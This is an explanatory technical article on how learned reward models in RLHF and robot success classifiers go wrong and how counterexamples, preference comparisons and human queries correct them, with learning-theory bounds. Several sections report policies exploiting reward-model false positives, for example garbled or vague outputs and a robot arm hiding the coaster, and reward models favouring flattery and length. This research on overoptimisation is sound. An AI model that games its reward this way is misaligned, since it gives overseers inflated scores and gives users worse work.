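# Correcting learned reward models with counterexamples, preference comparisons and active queries

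## What a reward model learns and how it goes wrong

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the better people would judge the response to be. Developers of language models use the reward model to train a second system, the policy, which writes responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

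A reward model is trained on perhaps tens of thousands of human judgements, but it can score any text, and some of its scores contradict what people would have judged. An output, or a pair of outputs, on which this happens is a counterexample. Much of the work of repairing reward models is finding counterexamples and training on them. Learning theory has long had guarantees about how many examples this process needs when the learner picks from a known set of hypotheses. Whether those guarantees hold for a neural network that scores long texts depends a good deal on how reward models are built and used.

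### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the rules of a game like Go supply one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that text generation has no equivalent of winning, so developers have to construct the reward from human data. Usually they ask people to compare answers, because someone who could not write an ideal answer can often tell which of two is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

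Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the procedure in three steps that later work has largely kept:

1. Collect comparisons. For each of many Reddit posts they sampled summaries from several sources, and hired labellers picked the better of two.
2. Fit a reward model. They took a language model already trained on human-written summaries, added an output layer that yields a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices.
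3. Train a policy. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to make the policy's summaries score highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same steps to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons of the current policy's output, but most of the comparisons here were of responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore trained on relatively little of the kind of text it would later score.

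Training in the third step carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, π₀ is the model from which training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's distribution has moved. With β at 0.5, a response that the policy now writes 100 times as often as at the start loses 2.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

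Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward model, but it leaves the policy unchanged and so avoids the compute needed for training. It draws n responses to the prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

To fit scores to choices, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

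P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, it predicts that 73% of judgements will favour A, and if the gap is 2, it predicts 88%. The loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made.

| Reward gap, A over B | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
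|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Disagreement among judges does not count against the model here. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the total loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, which predicts the 27 dissenting votes. Such disagreement is common in practice. The labellers who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Some of the remaining 30% or so is error in the reward model and some is difference of opinion, and the two can't be separated using the accuracy figure alone. For the same reason, a single vote against the reward model is a counterexample only if it reflects the judgement that the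 developers wanted the model to learn.

The loss also gives more weight to pairs that the model has in the wrong order. The size of its slope with respect to the gap between the two scores equals the probability the model gave to the option people did not choose. For a pair scored 2 points apart, that is 0.12 if the order is right and 0.88 if it is wrong, about seven times as much. A counterexample therefore changes the model far more than a confirmation does, which helps if its label is right and hurts if it is wrong.

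### The constant that comparisons leave open

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt scores of 3 and 1. A model that gave them 103 and 101 would predict the same choices and have the same loss. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts.

The constant does not harm the policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the KL penalty, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not favor any of them. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that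 human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

A reward model's score has meaning only relative to its scores for other responses to the same prompt, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. A false positive is a bad response that scores high compared with those others, and a false negative is a good response that scores low. When the model scores a bad response above a good one, the pair is a counterexample, but we need comparisons with further responses to tell whether the bad one is a false positive or the good one is a false negative.

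Other gaps in the data are not as harmless as the per-prompt constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. If nobody compares a sensible summary with a garbled one, the reward model can give the garbled one almost any score without increasing the training loss. Unlike the constant, that score changes what the policy learns to write.

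### Three kinds of error

**The model is overgeneral.** An overgeneral reward model gives high scores to outputs that people would not approve, typically ones unlike anything in its comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy trained very heavily against one of their reward models. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics included the phrase "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise" and ended with a plea for help. It summarized posts about a broken fridge and a stingy roommate in nearly the same words. Reward models of the same size in that project performed well on ordinary text. When given a summary and a copy with the participants' roles reversed, they picked the correct one 92.9% of the time. But labellers had not seen enough text like the policy's strange summaries for the reward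 model to learn to score it lower.

To measure such errors at scale, experimenters often replace people with a gold reward model, a larger reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The experimenter can then find the true score of any response by running the gold model. But a gold reward model is a neural network of much the same design as the proxy, so the set-up leaves out whatever is peculiar to human judgement.

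*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reports a false positive, a response with a proxy reward of 7.1 but a gold reward of −0.9. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The response named no company and instead said repeatedly that companies should ensure transparency, compliance and integrity.

**The model has learned a feature that only correlated with quality.** Here the comparisons cover the relevant kind of text but fit more than one explanation. If the better answers also tended to be longer, a model that scores thoroughness and a model that scores length will both fit the data. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6%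 of the time, so it underrated some good short summaries (false negatives).

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features and leave the rest alone. For example, a plain statement that exercise helps keep blood pressure healthy became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature. The preference models tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all the features. The reward models among them disagreed with it in more than 50% of cases on jargon and vagueness.

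The training data of these reward models did favour some of the features. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. But the strength of the preference in the data is a poor predictor of the size of the error. Lists were more strongly favoured than jargon, yet they produced the least conflict with people, about 15%, apparently because people do like lists in answers to many questions. Such features usually carry some real information about quality, which makes them awkward to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects the published evidence, cites work in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

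A reward model can also fit its data well and still go wrong because the labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the experimenter secretly showed them the response they had rejected as though they had picked it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rival answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The result undermines the idea that annotators would catch a mislabelled choice if asked to justify it. Because the experimenter made the swaps, the 91% figure is not an estimate of the share of bad labels in real datasets.

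Real datasets contain errors, sometimes large ones. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed every label that a trained model disagreed with, which was 25% of the labels in one public dataset and 20% in another. Training on the altered labels raised the policy's win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on the first dataset and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the second. The reversals probably corrected more labels than they corrupted, though the second gain is slight and neither gain shows that every reversal was correct.

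Bad labels are also hard to detect from the usual test score. When Wu deliberately swapped 10% of the labels in a training set, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, the damage was far worse when the swaps fell on close calls than when they fell on clear ones. Natural errors are concentrated in close calls, since annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes.

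The three errors call for different corrections. An overgeneral model needs judgements on kinds of text missing from its training data. A model that relies on length needs pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and more comparisons of the old kind will not help. Wrong labels need relabelling. However, the errors also occur together. As Wu raised the share of swapped labels to one half, which left only noise, the model came to rely more on length, and the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

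### Why search makes the errors worse

Training a policy against a reward model can make the reward model's errors more frequent, because the training searches for high-scoring outputs, including false positives, which are bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. By contrast, the inputs to an ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter tested on last month's mail, are largely independent of its mistakes. If the filter errs on one message in a thousand, its users see one error per thousand messages.

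Best-of-n sampling amplifies a reward model's rare errors. Suppose 0.1% of responses are bad but score above every good one. The highest-scoring of 64 draws is one of these responses 6% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws is one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. According to a formula that Rafailov and colleagues use, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If β is 0.5, overrating a response by 3 points makes it about 400 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored responses.

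If training continues long enough, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Later work used gold reward models to measure in detail how early the decline begins and what it depends on.

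*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues for one proposed defence, which is to fit several reward models to the same task, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and combine their scores. If three models score a garbled response at 7, 6 and −2, the spread suggests that the comparisons did not determine its value, and a cautious developer can train on the lowest score. Ensembles should help most against overgeneral models. They help much less when every member has learned the same wrong labels or the same bias towards long responses, because the members will then agree.

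False negatives are hard to notice for a different reason. When the reward model scores a good response too low, training moves the policy away from that response. The response then stops appearing in the policy's samples, so annotators who judge only those samples can't correct its score.

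## How examples and counterexamples narrow a set of hypotheses

Concept learning is the part of learning theory that deals with yes-or-no rules. A learner sees items labelled as inside or outside a concept and tries to find the rule behind the labels. It starts with a hypothesis space, the set of all rules it could end up with. Each label removes the rules that contradict it, and the theory's guarantees give the number of labels needed before only the right rule, or rules close to it, remain. These labels apply to single items, whereas most reward models learn from pairs.

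### The version space

Suppose a developer describes every answer by ten yes-or-no features: whether it is accurate, on topic, flattering or long, and whether it contains jargon, a joke, a greeting, a list, a source or an example. A hypothesis is a conjunction, a set of conditions that an answer must meet together, such as "accurate and without jargon". For each feature, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the feature, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 possibilities. One more hypothesis covers no answer, for a total of 59,050. Suppose also that people approve of an answer exactly when it is accurate, on topic and not flattering. The learner has to work this out from their judgements.

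The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every judgement so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method called candidate elimination that keeps track of all of them without going back to revise earlier steps. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The method stores only the narrowest and widest hypotheses that still fit, and every other surviving hypothesis lies between them, as the slides for Mitchell's later textbook explain.

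| Answer | Judgement | Narrowest hypothesis left | Widest hypothesis left | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Covers nothing | Covers everything | 59,050 |
| 1. Accurate, on topic and long, with a list, a source and an example; no flattery, jargon, joke or greeting | Good | All ten values of answer 1 | Covers everything | 1,024 |
| 2. Like answer 1, but short and without the list, source or example | Good | Accurate, on topic, no flattery, jargon, joke or greeting | Covers everything | 64 |
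| 3. Like answer 2, but flattering | Bad | Unchanged | No flattery | 32 |
| 4. Like answer 2, but inaccurate | Bad | Unchanged | Accurate, no flattery | 16 |
| 5. Like answer 2, but off topic | Bad | Unchanged | Accurate, on topic, no flattery | 8 |
| 6. Like answer 2, but with jargon, a joke and a greeting | Good | Accurate, on topic, no flattery | Unchanged | 1 |

Good answers rule out hypotheses that are too narrow. Answer 2 shows that people do not insist on a list, a source, an example or great length, so the learner drops those four conditions from its narrowest hypothesis. The learner also needs bad answers to rule out hypotheses that are too wide, because no good answer contradicts the rule that every answer is fine. It could not exclude that rule until it saw answer 3.

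A bad answer teaches the learner most when it has a single fault. If answer 4 had been both inaccurate and off topic, the learner would not have known which fault mattered. The answer would have eliminated only the 8 hypotheses that ignore both features, leaving 24 instead of 16, with two widest hypotheses to track instead of one. A good answer can settle several features at once, as answer 6 did. Six answers were enough here, but whoever picked them already knew the rule.

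### Counting mistakes

A learner without a helpful teacher can take a majority vote of the remaining hypotheses, predicting "good" if most of them cover a new answer and "bad" otherwise. After answer 2 in the table, 64 hypotheses remain. If the next answer differs from answer 2 only in having flattery and jargon, 16 of the 64 cover it, so the learner predicts "bad". If people like the answer, the learner discards the other 48 hypotheses.

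Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, calls this majority-vote method the halving algorithm. After each mistake, the learner discards the hypotheses that voted the wrong way, which are at least half of those remaining. With 59,050 hypotheses, 15 mistakes leave at most 59,050 / 2^15 = 1.8, so only one remains and the learner makes no more mistakes. In general, the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, rounded down, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. This limit holds for any sequence of answers, even one chosen by an adversary. It can't be used to predict when the mistakes will come, since an adversary could show the same easy answer a million times before a hard one.

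A logarithm grows slowly, so even very large hypothesis spaces need few corrections. Suppose an answer is bad if it has any of three particular flaws, and the learner must work out which three from a list of 1,000 candidates. There are about 166 million possibilities, but the halving algorithm makes at most 27 mistakes. However, it has to evaluate up to 166 million hypotheses for every prediction. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm avoids this by keeping one weight per candidate flaw, all starting at 1. It rejects an answer when the weights of the flaws present add up to more than a threshold. If it passes a bad answer, it doubles the weights of the flaws in that answer, and if it rejects a good one, it sets those weights to zero. Winnow needs much less computation, but Littlestone's bound for this case is 61 mistakes, 34 more than the bound for the halving algorithm.

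### Counterexamples from a teacher

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that shows a teacher a complete hypothesis. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an item on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. Angluin calls this exchange an equivalence query.

Angluin gives an example from poker. The target is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", the teacher can reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. This is a false positive, because the proposal includes it but the first hand loses. The teacher could also reply with a false negative, such as a queen-high hand with no pair against a jack-high hand, which the proposal excludes even though the first hand wins. The learner can't choose which kind it gets, and Angluin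 requires a method to succeed whichever counterexample the teacher picks.

Littlestone showed that any learner with a limit on its mistakes can also learn from counterexamples. The learner proposes its current rule to a teacher, who either confirms it or gives an example that the rule gets wrong. Each counterexample is a mistake the learner would have made, so a learner that makes at most 15 mistakes needs at most 16 queries, including the final one, which confirms the rule.

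The number of counterexamples needed depends on what the learner proposes. Suppose people approve of exactly one of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten features, and the learner proposes the combinations one at a time. The teacher can return each wrong guess as its own counterexample, which eliminates only that guess. The search can take 1,023 queries, and Angluin proves that no method does better in the worst case if it may propose only single combinations. But if the learner proposes that people approve of nothing, the only possible counterexample is the combination they do approve of, so one reply identifies it. The majority vote produces this proposal automatically, because 1,023 of the 1,024 hypotheses reject any given combination.

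The counterexample matters as much as the proposal. Another of Angluin's proofs shows that if the teacher says only "no", a learner of conjunctions over ten features may again need 1,023 queries, even if it can also ask people to judge answers it chooses. With counterexamples it needs at most 12. Angluin's method starts with all 20 possible conditions (each feature required to be yes and required to be no) and deletes those that a good answer violates. The first counterexample deletes ten conditions and each later one deletes at least one, so there can be at most 11 counterexamples. She also shows that this method amounts to taking a majority vote of the hypotheses without listing them.

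Many hypothesis spaces have no such shortcut. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no polynomial-time algorithm can exactly identify finite-state machines, or rules made by joining conjunctions with "or", from equivalence queries alone. A small logarithm therefore does not guarantee that a learner can find the right hypothesis with a practical amount of computation.

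### Random examples and random tests

Nobody can fill the role of Angluin's teacher for a reward model, because confirming a hypothesis would require checking it on every possible answer. Developers instead have a sample of judged answers. The standard guarantee for learning from a sample is that the learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a criterion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule the learner chooses must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of items drawn from the same source as the sample.

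For a finite hypothesis space, the number of examples follows from a short argument. Take a rule whose error rate is above ε. The chance that it agrees with m random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 59,050 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of 280 random examples. With 95% confidence, any conjunction that fits all 280 will be wrong on at most 5% of answers. An eleventh feature would triple the number of hypotheses but require only 22 more examples. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.1% would require far more, about 14,000 in total.

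The 280 examples guarantee less than the teacher's counterexamples did, because an approximately correct rule can be wrong about anything rare. Angluin illustrates this with a case where people approve a single combination of features. If each equivalence query must propose a single combination, the number of queries needed can double with every added feature, while the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. But if the approved combination appears in fewer than 5% of answers, a learner can miss it and still meet the criterion.

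Random testing can also replace the teacher. The learner proposes a hypothesis, and people judge randomly drawn answers until one contradicts it and becomes the counterexample. If no answer contradicts it after enough tests, the learner stops. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 0.1% of answers has at most a 0.999^n chance of passing n tests, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 tests. So if a hypothesis passes 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 0.1%.

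If the learner tests several hypotheses in turn, each test adds another chance of accepting a bad one. Angluin limits this risk by making each test longer than the last. A developer could allow a 2.5% chance of failure on the first test and halve it for each later test, which keeps the total below 5%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the first test then needs about 3,700 answers, and each later test needs about 700 more than the one before. Counterexamples also take longer to find as the hypothesis improves, from 20 judgements on average when it errs on 5% of answers to 1,000 when it errs on 0.1%.

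### Learning from good examples alone

A good answer never contradicts a hypothesis that is too wide. In the conjunction example, the learner can avoid this problem by choosing the narrowest hypothesis, since there is always exactly one. Angluin's method does this, and all of its counterexamples are good answers. In an infinite hypothesis space, preferring narrow hypotheses may not be enough.

Suppose people either limit answers to some number of words, which could be any number, or set no limit, and the learner sees only answers that they approved. If it always guesses that the limit is the length of the longest answer so far, it will never settle when there is no limit. If it instead decides there is no limit after seeing answers of up to 500 words, and the limit is in fact 500, every later answer will fit its mistaken belief. It could change its mind after a long run of answers with none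 above 500 words, but if there is no limit, an unlucky order of examples could make it switch back and forth forever. Seeing judgements on bad answers as well removes the difficulty, because a single rejection for length shows that there is a limit.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner can identify more kinds of language if it sees counterexamples as well as examples. He called a learner successful if its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct, however long that takes. By this standard, no learner can identify every regular language (a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise) from strings in the language alone. A learner that also sees strings labelled as outside the language can identify every language in the much larger context-sensitive class.

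*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to false statements by language models. In its setup, the true statements form an unknown set K, which belongs to a known list of candidate sets. The statements a language model can produce form a set G, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector receives the members of K one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in G. It succeeds if its verdict on the model eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

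Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could identify K, the set of all true statements, from the same examples. If K can be identified, the detector can check a language model's statements against it one by one. To prove the converse, they build a learner from a detector. True statements eventually rule out every candidate set that lacks some part of K, leaving only K itself and sets that contain K plus some falsehoods. The learner runs the detector on each remaining set as if it were a language model, and the detector flags the ones with falsehoods. Detection is therefore as hard as identification, which Gold and later Angluin had shown to be impossible for most infinite collections of candidate sets.

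Karbasi and colleagues introduce this failure with an example in which it does not occur. The candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner can identify the right set by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which settles on the correct value once the smallest member appears. This error does not affect the theorem, and detection from good examples does fail in the word-limit case above.

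Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is always possible when false statements are labelled as false. Their detector keeps a list of the statements labelled false and reports a hallucination if the language model can produce any of them. This works because every statement eventually appears with its label, so any falsehood the model can produce will end up on the list.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for RLHF, but the support is modest. Their detector never generalises from one false statement to another, whereas a reward model has to judge unlabelled texts. Their proof does not give the number of examples needed, and they leave open the effect of wrong labels. The negative theorem bears more directly on reward models, because it shows that more approved answers may never expose an overgeneral rule, even with unlimited data and computation.

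### VC dimension and the disagreement coefficient

The formula with ln|H| does not apply to an infinite hypothesis space, such as the set of length limits that may be any real number, even though a learner can easily find such a limit. The useful measure for these spaces is how many different ways the hypotheses can label a set of items. A hypothesis space shatters a set of items if, for every way of dividing them into good and bad, some hypothesis produces that division. The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the space shatters.

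The VC dimension of length limits is 1. A limit can allow or forbid a 200-word answer, but no limit allows 300 words and forbids 200. The VC dimension of conjunctions over ten features is 10. It is at least 10 because there are ten answers that conjunctions can divide in every way, each with "no" on a different feature and "yes" on the other nine. A conjunction rejects any chosen subset of these answers and accepts the rest if it requires "yes" on exactly the features that the chosen answers lack. The dimension is no more than 10 because no set of eleven answers can be divided in every way.

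The VC dimension d replaces ln|H| in the PAC guarantee. Up to a constant factor, (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε random examples are enough, whether the hypothesis space is finite or infinite. For large neural networks, d can far exceed the number of judgements available.

The VC dimension is a less reliable guide when the examples are not random. Littlestone proved that the number of mistakes an adversary can force is at least the VC dimension and at most log₂|H|. For the conjunctions, that is between 10 and 15, and Angluin's method makes at most 11. With 1,024 possible length limits, however, the VC dimension is still 1, while an adversary can force ten mistakes. The adversary asks about a 512-word answer, declares the learner's prediction wrong whatever it was, and repeats this at the midpoint of the limits that remain.

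The disagreement coefficient is useful when the learner can choose which items people judge. It measures how quickly the share of disputed items falls as the learner gets closer to the target. For any share r, D(r) is the share of items on which at least two hypotheses disagree, counting only hypotheses that differ from the target on at most a share r of items. The disagreement coefficient is the largest value of D(r)/r as r varies.

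If answer lengths are spread evenly, the limits that differ from the true one on at most 1% of answers lie within 1% of the length range on either side of it. At least two of these limits disagree on 2% of answers, so the coefficient is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. If instead exactly one of 1,024 equally common combinations is approved, any two hypotheses differ on only two combinations, or about 0.2% of answers. But each combination is approved under one hypothesis and rejected under the others, so some hypotheses disagree on every answer, and the coefficient is 512.

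When the coefficient is small, a learner can skip most judgements. After answer 5 in the table, the eight remaining hypotheses all reject any answer that is inaccurate, off topic or flattering. They disagree only about answers that have none of these faults but contain jargon, a joke or a greeting. If each feature is present in half of all answers, independently of the others, these make up 11% of answers, and the learner gains nothing from asking about the rest.

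### What the guarantees assume

The figures of 15 mistakes and 280 examples hold only if the right rule is in the hypothesis space. Suppose people want a source in long answers but not in short ones, which no conjunction can express. Answers 1 and 2 in the table would still both be good, and the learner would conclude that neither length nor sources matter. If people then reject a long answer without a source that otherwise resembles answer 2, that rules out all 64 remaining hypotheses, because they all cover it. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* notes that a version space can easily collapse in this way.

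Enlarging the hypothesis space as a remedy greatly increases the number of examples needed. If the learner allows every possible rule over the ten features, there are 2^1,024 hypotheses, and the PAC formula gives a sample size of more than 14,000 examples to learn about 1,024 combinations. Exactly half of the surviving rules label any combination that people have not yet judged as "yes", and the other half label it as "no". A learner can generalise to unjudged combinations only if it has ruled out most rules in advance.

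The labels must also be correct. One wrong label removes the target from the version space for good, and the error may go undetected until the space is empty. If 1% of labels are wrong, the chance that a sample of 280 contains no error is only 6%. A learner can cope with occasional random errors by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, instead of requiring a rule that makes none. It then needs more data. For a 95% chance that every conjunction's error rate on the sample is within five percentage points of its true rate, it needs about 2,900 examples. Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes also gives a meaningful result when no rule in the space is exactly right. It does not help if annotators consistently favour long answers, because the best-fitting rule will then favour them too.

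The PAC bound and the random tests also assume that the examples come from the distribution on which the rule will be used. The limit on mistakes doesn't need this assumption because it holds for any sequence of examples, but it requires someone to correct the learner each time it errs. If a reward model passes 3,000 random tests on the starting policy's answers, its error rate on answers like those is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Training then changes the policy's answers, and the tests don't limit the error rate on the new ones.

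## Negative examples and the positive examples that must accompany them

One way to correct a reward model as the policy changes is to repeatedly train it to give lower scores to the policy's highest-scoring outputs. Robotics researchers worked on this idea in the late 2010s, using reward models that judge single outcomes instead of pairs. The method works less well as the policy improves, because more of the outputs it marks down deserve their high scores.

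### The policy's own outputs as negatives

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster. Developers collect camera images of the finished task (the positives) and images of anything else (the negatives), and train a neural network, called a success classifier, to output the probability that an image shows success. The robot then learns by trial and error, often with the logarithm of that probability as its reward.

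Good negative examples are hard to collect in advance because a task can fail in too many ways to photograph them all. If the negatives all come from a robot moving its arm at random, the training images may not include one in which the arm hides the empty coaster. If the classifier scores such an image highly, the policy will learn to hold the arm in that position.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used the states its policy visited as negatives. The method, VICE, repeatedly runs the policy, trains the classifier to tell the resulting states from the success examples, and trains the policy against the updated classifier. If the policy exploits a false positive, that state soon becomes common among the negatives and its score falls.

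In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. Over five runs, it finished an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier, whose negatives came from a random policy, and 0.64 metres away with VICE. A reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere left the robot 1.61 metres away on average, though with wide variation between runs. That reward gives no guidance until the robot reaches the goal, whereas a learned score can rise as the robot gets closer. VICE also calculates its reward differently from the fixed classifier, so the new negatives may not account for the whole improvement.

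### How real successes lose their score

VICE uses the policy's outputs as negative examples without anyone checking them, so once the policy starts to succeed, its successes become negative examples too.

Suppose training uses equal numbers of positives and negatives. Let p+(x) be the share of positives that are outcome x, and p−(x) the share of negatives. If the classifier outputs D for x, that outcome adds an amount proportional to

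−p+(x) log D − p−(x) log(1 − D)

to the average loss. The loss is lowest where p+(x)/D equals p−(x)/(1 − D), which gives

D(x) = p+(x) / (p+(x) + p−(x))

At the start of training, the scores are what developers want. A failure appears only among the negatives and scores 0, while a success that the policy has not yet reached scores 1. But once the policy reaches a success as often as it appears in the positive examples, that success scores 0.5, even though the outcome is just as good.

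For example, a robot may put a book in either of two free slots, and half of the examples show each slot. If the policy uses the right slot 90% of the time, uses the left slot 5% of the time and drops the book 5% of the time, the ideal classifier scores the right slot 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and the left slot 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. The higher score rewards the policy for switching to the left slot, even if the right one is closer. A dropped book scores 0, so both successes still score higher than failure. The scores stop shifting when the policy uses the two slots equally often, as in the examples, and both score 0.5. This result is correct if the aim is to imitate the examples, but here the aim was only to shelve the book.

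The problem is worse for successes that the examples leave out. If no example shows the left slot, p+ is zero there and the ideal score is 0, the same as for a dropped book. A real network may still recognise the left slot because it resembles the right one. But a network trained for a long time on a few positives can memorise them, and it will then reject any success that looks different.

VICE deals with part of this by building the policy's behaviour into the classifier. Fu and colleagues use the form

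D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

where s is a state, a is the robot's action, π(a|s) is the known chance that the policy takes that action in that state, and p is the part that the network learns. The reward comes from p. If p is 0.8 and π rises from 0.1 to 0.8, D falls from 0.89 to 0.5, but p does not have to change. The formula allows for how often the policy takes an action once it is in a state. It does not allow for how often the policy gets there, so a frequently reached success can still lose reward before training settles. It also does nothing for a kind of success missing from the examples.

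### Asking people about high-scoring outcomes

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the robot shows a person images at fixed intervals during training. Each time, it shows the image that has scored highest since the last query, and the person says whether it shows success. Asking about the images with the most uncertain scores worked less well. The policy is trained to maximise the score, so a wrongly high score does more harm than an uncertain one.

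Singh and colleagues say they used queries to stop the policy from exploiting false positives and to need fewer success examples than Fu and colleagues, who had used between 500 and 10,000 per task. They do not mention the 0.5 problem, although a human "yes" also helps with it.

They tested four methods on a real robot arm, with 80 success images for each task. The percentages are success rates over ten trials.

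| Task | Queries | Training time | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

In the combined method, the image shown to the person is already among the negatives, so a "no" changes nothing, while a "yes" adds the image to the positives. The whole gain over VICE alone therefore came from new positive examples. On the mug task, at most 25 of them raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

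A confirmed success also remains among the negatives, but it makes up a much smaller share of them than of the positives. The mug task ran for about 6,200 steps. If one confirmed image were the only addition to the positives, by the end it would make up 1/81 of them and about 1/6,200 of the negatives. With equal sampling from the two sets, the ideal classifier would score that image at 0.99.

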